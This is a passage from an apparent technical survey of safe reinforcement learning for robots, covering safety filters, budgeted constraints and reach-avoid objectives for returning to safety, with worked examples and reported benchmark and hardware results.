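JointSAC's highest mean cost in any environment was 0.03, on the hopper. A fall ends the episode there, so this means about three falls in 100 runs. Some baselines earned more reward, such as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker and SAC-Lagrangian on the ant, but they had more violations. The cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341, which is possible only if one seed caused nearly all the violations.

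The filter is the more interesting comparison because it also uses a safety value based on the worst moment. Its cost was 0.01 or less in eight of the 11 environments, so it was often about as safe as JointSAC. But JointSAC earned more reward in ten environments, and almost three times as much on the hopper and the walker. The exception was an inverted pendulum, where both were close to the maximum of 1,000. A task policy that has never learned about the constraint keeps heading for the boundary, so the filter has to interrupt it repeatedly.

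The costs are near zero partly because of how the team chose the settings. For each environment, they used the largest K that caused no violations or instability, and a disturbance strength above which every method had many violations. When they varied K from 200 to 2,000, reward generally rose with K, but training on the walker became unstable at high values. This is a practical problem because the theory needs K to be very large.

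Rao and colleagues list this tuning as a limitation, along with the loss of the strict safety guarantee once neural networks replace the tables. The method also needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, which are hard to obtain outside simulation. The guarantee applies only to the trained policy, so it would not prevent accidents while a real robot is still learning.

### Separate training targets for safe and doomed states

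Safe Score Matching, from September 2026, divides states into safe and doomed, as Yu and colleagues did, but uses no multipliers. In states that the safety critic rates as safe, the policy learns to prefer actions with a high task value among those rated safe. In states rated as doomed, it ignores the task and learns to prefer actions that improve the worst future margin.

Li and colleagues train a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. They chose it because the safe actions may form separate groups. For example, a drone with an obstacle straight ahead can pass on the left or the right. A policy that outputs one average action with some random variation may choose an action between the two and crash. In a planar quadrotor test, the diffusion policy learned both routes and took either one from nearly the same starting point.

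Switching correctly between the two targets depends on the safety critic's accuracy. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error is at most ε, it can mistake a doomed state for a safe one only if the true safety value is between −ε and 0. Requiring a learned value of at least ε would rule out such mistakes. However, ε is unknown for a network trained on samples, and they kept the threshold at zero in their experiments.

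On the half-cheetah task where the 2022 method was unstable, Safe Score Matching earned a reward of 2,754 with a mean cost of 0.0. On a swimming task, it earned a reward of 45 with a mean cost of 0.5, while the 2022 method earned 75 with a cost of 14.5. It also had the best results at holding a simulated F-16 fighter jet in a low-altitude band. Its weakest safety result was on a quadrotor task whose reference path repeatedly approaches the boundary. It tracked that path most accurately, but it rated the fewest states as safe, and a competing method's safe ratings were more often correct.

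### Safe for a given budget

A hard constraint is of little use if no policy can satisfy it. For example, a ship in a crowded strait may be unable to avoid passing close to another vessel. A violation is then unavoidable from every state on its route, and a method that ignores the task in such states never gets the ship to port.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, make the safe set depend on the agent's remaining budget, which is how much cost it may still incur. For each state and action, their method first learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost achievable from then on. An action is allowed if Q_C(s, a) is no larger than the remaining budget, so the same state may be unsafe with a budget of 5 but safe with a budget of 10.

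Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.9, and an action costs 3 now. If the lowest possible future cost from the next state is 8, then Q_C is 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, which exceeds the budget, so the agent may not take the action. If that future cost is 7, Q_C is 9.3 and the action is allowed. The remaining budget is then (10 − 3)/0.9 ≈ 7.8, where dividing by 0.9 compensates for discounting.

If outcomes are random, this way of tracking the budget can fail. Suppose the action leads with equal probability to a state with a lowest future cost of 2 or one with 12. The average is still 7, so the action is allowed, but in the second state a budget of 7.8 is too small for any policy. Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by setting the new budget to the lowest possible cost from the state the agent actually reaches, plus the part of the old budget that it did not need. The new budgets are 2.8 and 12.8, so the agent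 always has an allowed action. They prove that the expected total cost stays within the original budget. This guarantee is again only about the average, and an agent that reaches the second state may incur a total cost of 14.5.

The cost estimate depends on neither the reward nor the policy that maximizes it, so the method avoids the multipliers of the 2022 method and the circular dependence of the joint operator. The method learns from a fixed set of recordings, and a single trained policy works with different budgets. During training, the algorithm pairs each recorded action with random budgets large enough to allow it, so it can use every recording.

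The 38 benchmark tasks fell into three groups, and the average cost in each group was between 57% and 81% of the budget. Some competing methods earned more reward, but usually by exceeding the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained the method on records of real ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. The method completed 88% of test voyages, compared with 73% for the best competing method. Its rate of close encounters was 0.26, slightly higher than the competing method's 0.23 but lower than the 0.30 for the human crews in the records.

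## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out, without changing the task policy. It lets through actions it classifies as safe and changes or replaces the rest. An engineer can use the same filter with many task policies, or even with a human driver, as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Switching at the last moment

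The simplest version, the *least restrictive filter*, uses a learned safety value V and its corresponding safety policy. If the proposed action leads to a state where V is zero or more, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes the safety policy's action. If V is exact, the task policy can take any action that keeps the robot in the safe set, and the robot never leaves that set.

Suppose a task policy drives the car toward the wall at a steady 10 m/s. The safety value is d − v²/10, so the filter does nothing until the car is about 10 m away. It then goes from no braking to the full 5 m/s² in one time step.

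The filter intervenes only at the boundary, so it leaves no room for error. If the learned value is half a metre too high, braking starts at 9.5 m and the car hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. The filter can also switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call *chattering*. If the brakes grip slightly better than the value function assumes, braking raises V above zero, so the task policy regains control, speeds up the car and triggers the filter again. Switching at V = 0.5 instead of V = 0 would allow for the half-metre error, but the car would brake just as suddenly.

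### Slowing down before the boundary

A smoother filter uses the barrier condition, with the learned safety value as its safety function. Among all actions u that satisfy

Q(s, u) ≥ (1 − α) · V(s)

it picks the one closest to the proposed action. Q(s, u) is the safety value of taking u now and acting as safely as possible afterward. If V is exact and not negative, some action always qualifies, because the safest action has Q = V, so the condition keeps the robot in the safe set.

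With α = 0.2 and steps of 0.1 s, the car may lose at most a fifth of its safety value V per step. Holding 10 m/s reduces V by 1 m per step, so the filter starts to act once V drops below 5 m, about 15 m from the wall. It first brakes at about 1 m/s² and increases to 4 m/s² over the next 0.7 seconds.

The gentler rule does not correct a value that is too high everywhere. With the same half-metre error, the car would still reach the wall at about 2 m/s. The rule should work better when only a few states near the boundary have errors, because it slows the car before the car gets there.

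*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested both filters with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. An ordinary barrier filter needs equations of motion to predict where each action leads, and the simulator doesn't provide them. A learned Q doesn't need them because it rates each action directly. The network took 133 inputs, such as speed, tyre slip and distance to the track edge, and trained for more than three weeks.

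Each driver had the barrier filter, the least restrictive filter or no help, and all knew they might receive assistance. The barrier filter made driving safer and more satisfying than no help, without reducing the drivers' control or comfort. Compared with the least restrictive filter, it gave drivers more control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as safe. Both filters used the same learned value, so the differences between them came from how they intervened.

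### Allowing for the worst disturbance

The racing filter assumes that nothing disturbs the car. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues extended it with a value that also depends on a disturbance d:

Q(s, u, d) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }

The filter now accepts an action only if the condition holds for the worst disturbance:

min over d of Q(s, u, d) ≥ (1 − α) · V(s)

If the values are exact, the earlier argument still works. The safest action satisfies the condition against every disturbance in the allowed range, so the filter always has at least one action available and protects the entire safe set.

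The filter uses a single disturbance from the learned disturbance player, because searching for the worst disturbance for every candidate action would be too slow on a robot. This weakens the guarantee. If the learned player is only locally the worst, the filter protects against similar disturbance policies, but a very different attack may succeed.

In the pendulum test, two filters with hand-designed barrier functions also kept all 20 runs safe, but they recognised a much smaller safe set. In the test on the simulated four-legged robot, the walking controller stayed safe in 8 of 50 trials without a filter, 19 with the least restrictive filter and all 50 with the barrier filter. The least restrictive filter chattered so much that the robot often made little progress, while the barrier filter changed the proposed actions less and let the robot keep walking.

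However, the test used the same disturbance player that the barrier filter relies on to check actions, so the filter could predict the attack exactly. A newly trained adversary would be a harder test.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A filter that only avoids failure can prevent a robot from finishing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. In simulation, such a filter left the robot with its hind legs on the starting side. With another filter, which also required the robot to reach the far side, the robot jumped but did not land safely.

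The proposed filter uses two safety values. The first treats leaving the target area as a failure, so it identifies the states from which the robot can stay there safely. The second measures whether the robot can reach one of those states without failing and without entering the target area in a state from which it cannot safely stay. The filter applies a barrier condition to these values. With this filter, the robot crossed the gap and stayed upright in simulation and on hardware.

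### Simulating the outcome before acting

A filter can also test an action in a simulator instead of trusting a learned number. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, do this by simulating a short game between the safety policy and the learned disturbance player:

1. Start the simulator in the robot's current state and apply the task policy's proposed action.
2. Let the safety policy take over, while the disturbance player attacks throughout.
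3. Allow the proposed action if the simulated robot reaches a stable, lowered stance within three seconds without falling. Otherwise, switch to the safety policy.

In practice, wireless delays meant that the filter ran about 3.5 times a second, and each decision covered several steps.

The simulation runs the actual safety policy and computes the consequences with a physics engine, so apart from errors in the simulator, only the disturbance is uncertain. If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found an allowed disturbance that would make the robot fall after the proposed action, even if it then followed the safety policy, but if it survives, a stronger adversary might still have made it fall.

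Requiring a stable stance matters because a robot can still be upright when the simulation ends but already be falling. In simulated tests, the filter kept the robot completely safe even when it simulated only ten steps ahead, though it intervened more often than with longer horizons. At such short horizons, a version that checked only for falls, without requiring a stable stance, had more failures than the task policy had without a filter.

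Nguyen and colleagues trained their policies in simulation with pushes of up to 50 newtons on flat ground. They then tested them on a real Ghost Robotics S40 by pulling it with a rope and having it walk over soft mounds and a slope, which were not part of the training. The value-based filter in the table switches to the safety policy when the learned value falls below a threshold.

| Controller | Safe runs with tugging | Tugs withstood | Safe runs on uneven ground |
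|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Value-based filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

The tugs differed between runs, so this is only a rough comparison. The filter also slowed the robot, whose successful runs on uneven ground took about 2.5 times as long as with the task policy alone. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter survived 8 of 10 tugging runs and failed only when forces exceeded 100 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller survived 7 of 10, so the filter's advantage there was small.

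In a harsher simulated test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically against the gameplay filter, with the same limit of 50 newtons. The robot survived only 3% of 1,000 games, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces. The filter therefore did not provide worst-case safety, even within the range of its training. The team advises against relying on it alone in a truly safety-critical system.

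A later simulation-based filter, *Shield-Loco* (2026), adjusts the planned positions of a robot's next five footsteps to avoid obstacles. It replans three times a second while the walking policy stays fixed.

### Why a perfect filter costs no long-run performance

A safety filter's interventions can prevent a robot from earning reward. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is no trade-off between safety and performance if the filter is perfect and the task policy trains with it.

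A *perfect filter* replaces every action that might take the agent out of the safe set with one that cannot, and passes all other actions unchanged. During training, the filter is part of the environment. The task policy proposes actions and receives the reward for whatever the robot actually does. The argument runs as follows:

1. The robot carries out only safe actions, so no policy in the filtered environment can earn more than the best safe policy.
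2. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions. The filter passes them all, so this policy earns as much with the filter as without it.
3. The highest possible reward is therefore the same in both cases. If a trained policy comes within ε of this maximum, it is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter runs after training.

The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect, that the filter, environment and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. It also needs technical conditions, such as a closed safe set. It applies only to final performance, which a policy reaches only if the learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy.

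In the JointSAC tests, a task policy with a run-time filter earned much less reward than JointSAC. The theorem does not apply to those tests because the task policy was trained without the filter. If a reward lies behind a wall, for example, such a policy keeps driving toward it, and the filter stops it before it earns anything. A policy trained with the filter learns that this route earns nothing and turns toward a smaller reward that it can reach safely. The filter in those tests was also a learned approximation, and an approximation that blocks safe actions can lower even the best achievable reward.

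Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds for each method. In one task the car drove to a goal past pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a walled square. The car had no violations during training with a filter that simulated the outcome of each action. It had some with a filter that relied on a learned value, but fewer than with either of two standard methods without filters. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as those methods. The result with no violations came from a favourable case, because this car can always make itself safe by stopping, which most walking robots cannot do.

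### Training through a learned filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply this recipe to a humanoid robot. To save time, a neural network learns to correct each proposed action directly, instead of searching for a safe one at every step. Training minimises

(size of the correction)² + λ · max{ 0, δ − Q(s, u) }

where u is the corrected action, δ is a small safety margin and λ is a large penalty weight. If the proposed action is safe enough, the best correction is zero. If no action is safe, the second term favours whichever action does the least predicted harm, so the robot needs no separate emergency policy. The task policy trains through this filter with only the task reward.

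In the first test, the agent controlled the acceleration of a point that had to stay within one unit of the origin, although the reward was highest two units away. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with the 2022 multiplier method, reward penalties, a method that alternates between improving reward and improving safety, and a barrier filter based on a simplified model. From starts where safety was possible, FAITH was always safe, and its return was within 1% of the exact optimum and higher than that of any other safe method. From starts where safety was impossible, it matched the lowest harm that any of these methods achieved.

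FAITH was also the only method without violations when a simulated car had to circle inside walls. Zhang and colleagues used this task to test the explanation for the JointSAC results. When they trained the task policy without the filter and added the filter afterward, the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96. Training a new task policy through a finished filter gave 18.46, so the filter and the policy do not have to learn at the same time.

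The humanoid tests used a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as one where a person is standing. With FAITH, the robot stayed safe in 99.95% of 4,096 walking runs and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80%. At one setting, the simplified barrier filter did almost as well, with 99.71% of runs safe and nearly the same return, even though its task policy had trained without it. Adding a filter after training evidently reduces performance less when the task seldom requires the robot to approach the boundary.

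In a second test, each run began with a strong push. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier filter, but its return was 80 instead of 116. It often stayed safe by letting the robot fall away from the protected area, since a fall did not count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also showed this on a real robot but did not measure how often it worked.

FAITH has no formal guarantee, because its value is discounted and both the value and the filter are approximations. Its safety is also sensitive to the penalty weight. On the simple point task, half of the chosen maximum weight still gave almost complete safety, but a quarter of it made nearly every run unsafe.

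### Robots that compete under filters

In a contest, a robot must also deal with an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The S2C method first trains a robust safety filter with *MAGICS*, the adversarial training algorithm with a local convergence proof. It then trains the two task policies against each other and against older versions of themselves. The filters stay active throughout this training and afterward.

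Wu and colleagues extend the separation theorem to this setting. Suppose both filters are perfect and the two trained policies are in equilibrium, so neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. Then the players are also in equilibrium in the original game, provided both use only safe policies. This is because a perfect filter passes every action of a safe policy, so any gain from switching to another safe policy would also have been possible during training. The theorem does not cover an opponent willing to crash.

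A simulated tournament compared S2C with four safe reinforcement learning methods. One ended an episode after a violation, one subtracted a penalty from the reward, and two limited the average number of violations. Each method also competed in a second version, with S2C's filter added only after training. S2C won 76.5% of its games, and none of the eight alternatives won more than 56%.

Adding the filter afterward made the other methods safer but hardly better at winning. Their safe rates rose by up to 22 percentage points, to between 84% and 92%, compared with 90% for S2C. But their win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points, because the policies kept choosing actions that the filter had to override. In another version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter afterward even hurt some of them. The win rate of the method that ended episodes after a violation fell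 from 68% to 46%, while S2C won 77.5% of games.

Even with its filter, S2C violated a safety rule in one game out of ten. Its strongest opponent in the tournament beat it by 11 percentage points (wins minus losses), compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. That opponent came from a fixed group, so an adversary trained specifically against S2C could find more weaknesses, as happened with the gameplay filter.

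A real robot also played against a person, ten times in each role. As the attacker, S2C scored in seven games and stayed safe in eight, while the best of the four unfiltered methods scored in five and stayed safe in six. As the defender, S2C defended successfully in seven games and that method in six. With so few games, the differences are uncertain, and the hardware tests did not include the methods with a filter added after training.

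## Objectives that make an agent return to safety quickly

A hard push or an error in the learned value can leave an agent outside the safe set even when it runs a filter. A crash can't be undone, but a drone that has climbed above its permitted height can descend, and a speeding car can slow down. When a failure is recoverable, the agent should return to the safe set, preferably soon. The safety value gives it little incentive to do so, because that value depends only on the worst moment of the trajectory.

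### Why the worst margin is a poor guide back

Suppose a drone's margin is −4, and it can either stay there or move to a place where the margin stays at +1. The undiscounted safety Bellman equation gives staying a value of min{−4, −4} = −4 and leaving a value of min{−4, 1} = −4. The 2019 equation also gives −4 for both at any γ, so neither equation gives the drone a reason to leave. If the way back leads briefly through a margin of −5, the undiscounted equation gives leaving a value of −5, and the drone has a reason to stay.

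The table compares three paths. Paths A and C end in the safe set, and B never does.

| Path | Violation | Lowest margin | Discounted sum of violations, γ = 0.9 | Steps outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 for one step | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 forever | −4 | 40 | No end |
| C | 1 for six steps | −1 | 4.69 | 6 |

Lowest margin ranks the paths C, B, A from best to worst, so the path that never returns ranks above one that returns after a single step. By discounted sum, C is slightly better than A, and B is far worse. By time outside, A is best.

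The safest return and the fastest return are therefore different goals, and a designer has to choose between them. The preferred path can also depend on γ. When γ is above about 0.927, path C's discounted sum exceeds 5, and path A ranks first on that measure too. A designer who cares only about speed can give every step outside the safe set a penalty of 1, regardless of the violation's severity. The paths then rank A, C, B at any γ, but the agent no longer distinguishes between exceeding a limit slightly and exceeding it by a lot.

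### Switching to the least total violation

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presents RESPO, a method that uses the discounted sum outside the safe set. The 2022 multiplier method of Yu and colleagues instead maximises the worst margin there. Ganai, Gong and colleagues object that an agent trained to maximise the worst margin may never return to the safe set and gets a weak training signal. If the drone shortens path C from six steps to three, its worst margin is still −1, but its discounted sum falls from 4.69 to 2.71.

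RESPO learns three quantities for each state:

- V_r, the expected discounted reward
- V_c, the expected discounted sum of violations, where a state that is not a failure costs nothing
- p, an estimate of the chance of ever violating, which comes from a discounted yes-or-no backup

The policy then maximises

(1 − p) · [V_r − λ · V_c] − p · V_c

If p is 0, the objective is ordinary learning with a multiplier λ, which grows until V_c is zero. Costs are never negative, so V_c can be zero only if the policy never violates the constraint. If p is 1, the reward drops out and the policy learns only to reduce violations. For p between 0 and 1, a unit of violation counts λ + p/(1 − p) times as much as a unit of reward. With λ = 5, this weight is 5.25 at p = 0.2 and 14 at p = 0.9.

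The aim is for p to describe the safest possible policy, which the agent doesn't have at the start of training. RESPO therefore updates p more slowly than the policy. If p learned faster, it would reflect the current policy's mistakes and mark as hopeless some states that a better policy could handle. If p learned too slowly, λ could become very large in the meantime and make it hard to earn any reward. When Ganai and colleagues made p learn faster or slower, the policies became too cautious and earned little reward.

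### When the least total violation leads back

An agent that minimises total discounted violation may still choose to stay outside the safe region. Suppose returning takes three steps with a violation of 5 each, while staying put adds a violation of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 for returning and 10 for staying, so the agent stays. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 14.26 and 20, so it returns. The agent's choice changes at about γ = 0.928.

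Ganai and colleagues prove that a high enough γ always brings the agent back if the following conditions hold:

- The environment is deterministic and the episode never ends.
- Some policy can get from the current state, in a finite number of steps, to a state from which it never violates the constraint again.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for RESPO's objective.

The proof compares the cost of returning with the cost of staying out. If a return takes n steps and no violation exceeds c_max, it costs at most

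c_max · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

which approaches n · c_max as γ approaches 1. An agent that never returns must keep violating the constraint. If each violation is at least c_min and they are never more than w steps apart, its total cost is at least

c_min · γʷ/(1 − γʷ)

which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Beyond some γ, returning is therefore cheaper.

A designer seldom knows n or w, so usually cannot calculate how high γ must be. The proof also assumes that a largest gap w exists. This is true in a system with finitely many states, where a fixed policy ends up repeating a cycle, but in other systems the gaps could keep growing. Even where the result applies, it guarantees only that the agent returns to safety in a finite number of steps, which could be very large. A separate theorem shows that training converges, but only to a locally optimal policy.

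The 2023 experiments compared RESPO with seven other safe methods on six simulated tasks with up to 76 observation dimensions. RESPO usually earned the most reward. Where another safe method earned more, it had several times as many violations as RESPO. When a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, the 2022 multiplier method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On the half-cheetah task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods.

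In one test, Ganai and colleagues isolated the effect of the discounted sum by keeping the estimate p but going back to the worst violation. The total cost became very high, which supports their argument about the training signal. However, the comparisons measured reward and total cost, so they do not show how quickly agents returned to safety after leaving it.

### Making the safe set a target

Returning to safety can also be treated as a *reach-avoid problem*, in which the agent must reach a target set, here the safe set, without entering the failure set on the way. Because the agent has already broken a rule, failure has to mean something more serious than breaking that rule. For the drone above its height limit, the target is every state from which it can stay below the limit, and failure is hitting a building on the way down.

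Let ℓ(s) be the *target margin*, which is zero or more exactly when the agent is in the target. The equation that Hsu and colleagues use is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner maximum lets the agent use its current target margin or continue to a better one. The outer minimum makes the value negative if the agent fails before reaching the target. V is nonnegative exactly when the agent can reach the target safely.

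This value contains no incentive to hurry. If ℓ is 1 after arrival and g is always 2, every state from which the agent can return has a value of 1, whether the target is one step away or a thousand. All actions that keep the return possible are tied, so the agent could put it off forever. The discounted form removes the tie:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

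Suppose ℓ is −1 before arrival and γ is 0.9. One step from the target, the value is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Two steps away, it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. The value keeps falling with each additional step from the target.

| Steps from target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Suppose the episode continues at each step with probability γ = 0.9. An agent seven steps from safety then arrives before the episode ends with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If arrival counts as +1 and an early end as −1, the average is slightly negative, so the discounted value marks the return as impossible even though a real agent would be certain to arrive.

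In the corresponding example, the 2019 equation also starts to miss a coming failure when it is seven steps away, and both distances grow in the same way as γ rises. But here the error makes a recoverable state look unrecoverable, which is usually less dangerous than making a doomed state look safe. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with a non-negative discounted value always lies inside the true reach-avoid set and never shrinks as γ rises. Under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1. With exact computation, the agent can therefore rely on a non-negative value to mean that it can return to safety, but it should not give up because of a negative one.

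Discounting favours early arrival, but the agent doesn't always choose the earliest. In the same example, a place with a target margin of 2 that is six steps away has a value of 0.59, while one with a margin of 1 that is three steps away has a value of 0.46. The agent therefore chooses the first place, taking twice as long to get further inside the target. A target margin with just two values, one inside the target and one outside, avoids this trade-off as long as g stays above both.

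The guarantee against false optimism also no longer holds when a neural network estimates the value. Hsu and colleagues measured the rate of false successes, where the value predicted success but the learned policy failed. The rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simple simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game between an attacker and a defender. They address this by simulating the learned policy first, as the gameplay filter does. This rules out false successes if the simulator is accurate and there is no unknown opponent.

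In a random environment, it is seldom possible to say for certain whether a policy will reach the target without failing. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a contraction whose value is a lower bound on the probability that it will. Its algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy that meets a required probability of success.

### Using the safety value as the target margin

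To set up the return problem, the agent must know where the safe set is. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, show that the safety value can supply this information directly. Their *reach-stay* task requires the agent to get to a point after which it never violates the constraint again. It has two stages:

1. Compute the ordinary safety value, V_safe.
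2. Use V_safe as the target margin in a second problem: V_return(s) = max{ V_safe(s), max over a of V_return(s′) }.

The second equation is the reach-avoid equation without a failure set. If the margin on paths A and C is +1 after the return, V_return is 1 at the start of both paths and −4 at the start of B, so the agent prefers any path that returns over one that does not. With the discounted form and γ = 0.9, the values are 0.4 for A, 0.06 for C and −4 for B, so paths that spend less time outside have higher values.

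The severity of a violation still affects these discounted values. If path A's single-step violation were 10 instead of 5, its value would be 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and an immediate return would look impossible. Limiting the target margin to at least −1 would raise the value to 0.8.

A robot that people or gusts of wind keep pushing out of its safe region may be unable to stay safe forever. Sharpless and So's team also derive a Bellman backup for a weaker requirement, that the agent must always be able to return to the target. With discounting, this backup favours shorter loops.

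The VDPPO algorithm learns all the linked values at once. In hardware tests, a small drone and a four-legged robot used it to herd three other drones through a gap toward an area where they had to stay. The VDPPO paper warns that numerical margins can have side effects. For example, a robot may reach its target and then move far away because that increases its safety margin.

### Staying safe after reaching another target

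An agent that reaches the exact safe set can stay safe by definition, but many targets do not have this property. For example, if an aircraft must fly into a block of airspace, a steep dive into it solves the reach-avoid problem even if the pilot cannot pull up afterward, because the problem ends on arrival.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, call the stricter version the *reach-always-avoid problem*. Its value is

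V(s) = max over policies of [ min{ highest target margin at any time, lowest safety margin at any time } ]

The agent must now avoid failure both before and after arrival. They prove that this problem reduces to an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a modified target margin:

ℓ̃(s) = min{ ℓ(s), V_safe(s) }

Suppose the aircraft can enter the airspace in a dive or in level flight, with a target margin of 1 either way. If the safety value is −3 in the dive and 2 in level flight, the modified margins are −3 and 1, so only entering in level flight now counts as reaching the target.

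The best action can depend on what has already happened. A robot might accept a small penalty for knocking over a traffic cone to reach a target beyond it, but it has no reason to do so if it has already visited the target. A policy that receives only the robot's current state cannot distinguish these situations. Sharpless and Hirsch's team therefore gives the policy two more inputs, the highest target margin and the lowest safety margin so far, and proves that no other information about the past could improve the result.

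DOHJ-PPO learns the safety value and the reach-always-avoid value at the same time, with a separate policy for each. Training runs for the safety policy start in states that the main policy has visited. Otherwise, the safety policy might become good at staying safe in a region far from the target, where its estimates have little use.

The tests covered a hopping robot, a simulated F-16, a navigation task and the half-cheetah. Each had a reach-always-avoid version and a version with two targets to reach. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task when compared with ten other methods, including RESPO. Most of the other methods often reached the target or stayed safe, but few regularly did both. DOHJ-PPO also needed the fewest steps to succeed, a measure closer to quick return than RESPO's total cost. However, the runs did not start with the agent already in violation,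 because a single failure at any time rules out success in this problem.

The decomposition assumes that each action has one certain outcome. To check how much this matters, the team added random noise to the half-cheetah's velocities. Up to a moderate noise level, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate on the reach-always-avoid task was 8% to 22% above that of the next best method. At the highest level, all methods did equally badly. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the training is.

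### Returning by a deadline

For some agents a return is useful only if it happens in time. A drone must be back at its dock before the battery runs out, and a robot that learns without human help must be in a suitable starting position when the next episode begins. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, make the time left part of the value. In discrete steps and without disturbances, the value with k steps left is

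V(s, 0) = min{ ℓ(s), g(s) }

V(s, k) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′, k − 1) }

V is zero or more if the agent can be in the target at the deadline without failing on the way. The full version assumes the worst disturbance. If the agent can safely stay in the target, as it usually can at a dock, it can be there at the deadline if and only if it can arrive by then.

An agent with time to spare does not have to go straight back. A safety filter changes the task policy's actions only when needed to satisfy a barrier condition on V. For example, a drone might fly at up to 2 m/s with no obstacles around it and have to end within 2 m of its dock. Its target margin is 2 m minus its distance from the dock. At 20 m with 15 seconds left, V is 2, the highest possible, because the drone can reach the centre of the dock in time. It can hover for five seconds and V will still be 2.

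With ten seconds left, hovering would lower the value by 2 per second. If the barrier condition lets the value fall by at most half its size per second, which is 1 per second at this point, the drone must start flying home at 1 m/s or faster. The required speed rises toward 2 m/s as the value shrinks, and a drone that flies as slowly as the filter allows ends just inside the edge of the target.

Begzadić and colleagues tested the filter while an agent learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart, which has a four-dimensional state. The cart had to stay within 1.5 m of the centre, and the pole could not pass through a forbidden range of angles on one side. After each 15-second episode, the cart had to be in a narrow zone with the pole hanging almost still. The table shows the share of unsafe training episodes, averaged over five random seeds.

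| Method | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| No filter | 99.437% |
| Filter that only avoids failure | 0.563% |
| Filter with timed return | 0.070% |
| Filter with timed return, no resets | 0.000% |

In the version without resets, each episode began where the previous one ended. The agents with timed return ended episodes close to the target zone throughout training, while the others ended them all over the state space. Rewards in the first ten seconds were similar for all four methods, so the need to return hardly slowed learning.

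The method needs the system's equations of motion, and computing its value function was practical because the system was small. Its theory covers only states from which the agent can still return in time, so the filter preserves the agent's ability to return but guarantees nothing once the agent has lost it.

### Barrier conditions outside the safe set

An ordinary barrier condition requires an agent outside the safe set to keep getting closer to the boundary, but never to cross it. The rule h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now) limits how fast h may fall when h is positive and requires h to rise when h is negative. With α = 0.2, a value of −1 must become at least −0.8, then −0.64, then −0.51. After ten steps the required value is −0.11, and after twenty it is −0.01. The agent may move faster than this, but a filter that changes the task policy's actions as little as possible does not push it to.

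The agent may also have no action that satisfies the condition. The standard definition, which Begzadić and colleagues quote, requires such an action to exist only inside the set. The exact safety value works well inside the set but is a poor choice outside it. For the car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, V is −2, and the barrier condition requires it to rise to −1.6 at the next step. Full braking only keeps V at −2, because no action can improve the worst moment while it still lies ahead.

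Requiring h to rise by a fixed minimum amount at each step would ensure that the agent crosses back to safety, provided that some action can always achieve this rise. With a minimum of 0.2, an agent at h = −1 is back within five steps. Such an action always exists if h is the negative of the smallest number of steps in which the agent can return. Without disturbances, each step along the fastest route raises this h by exactly 1, so a filter can require that gain from any state where a return is possible. But to learn this h, the agent must first solve the fastest-return problem.

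## Reward shaping and learned recovery policies

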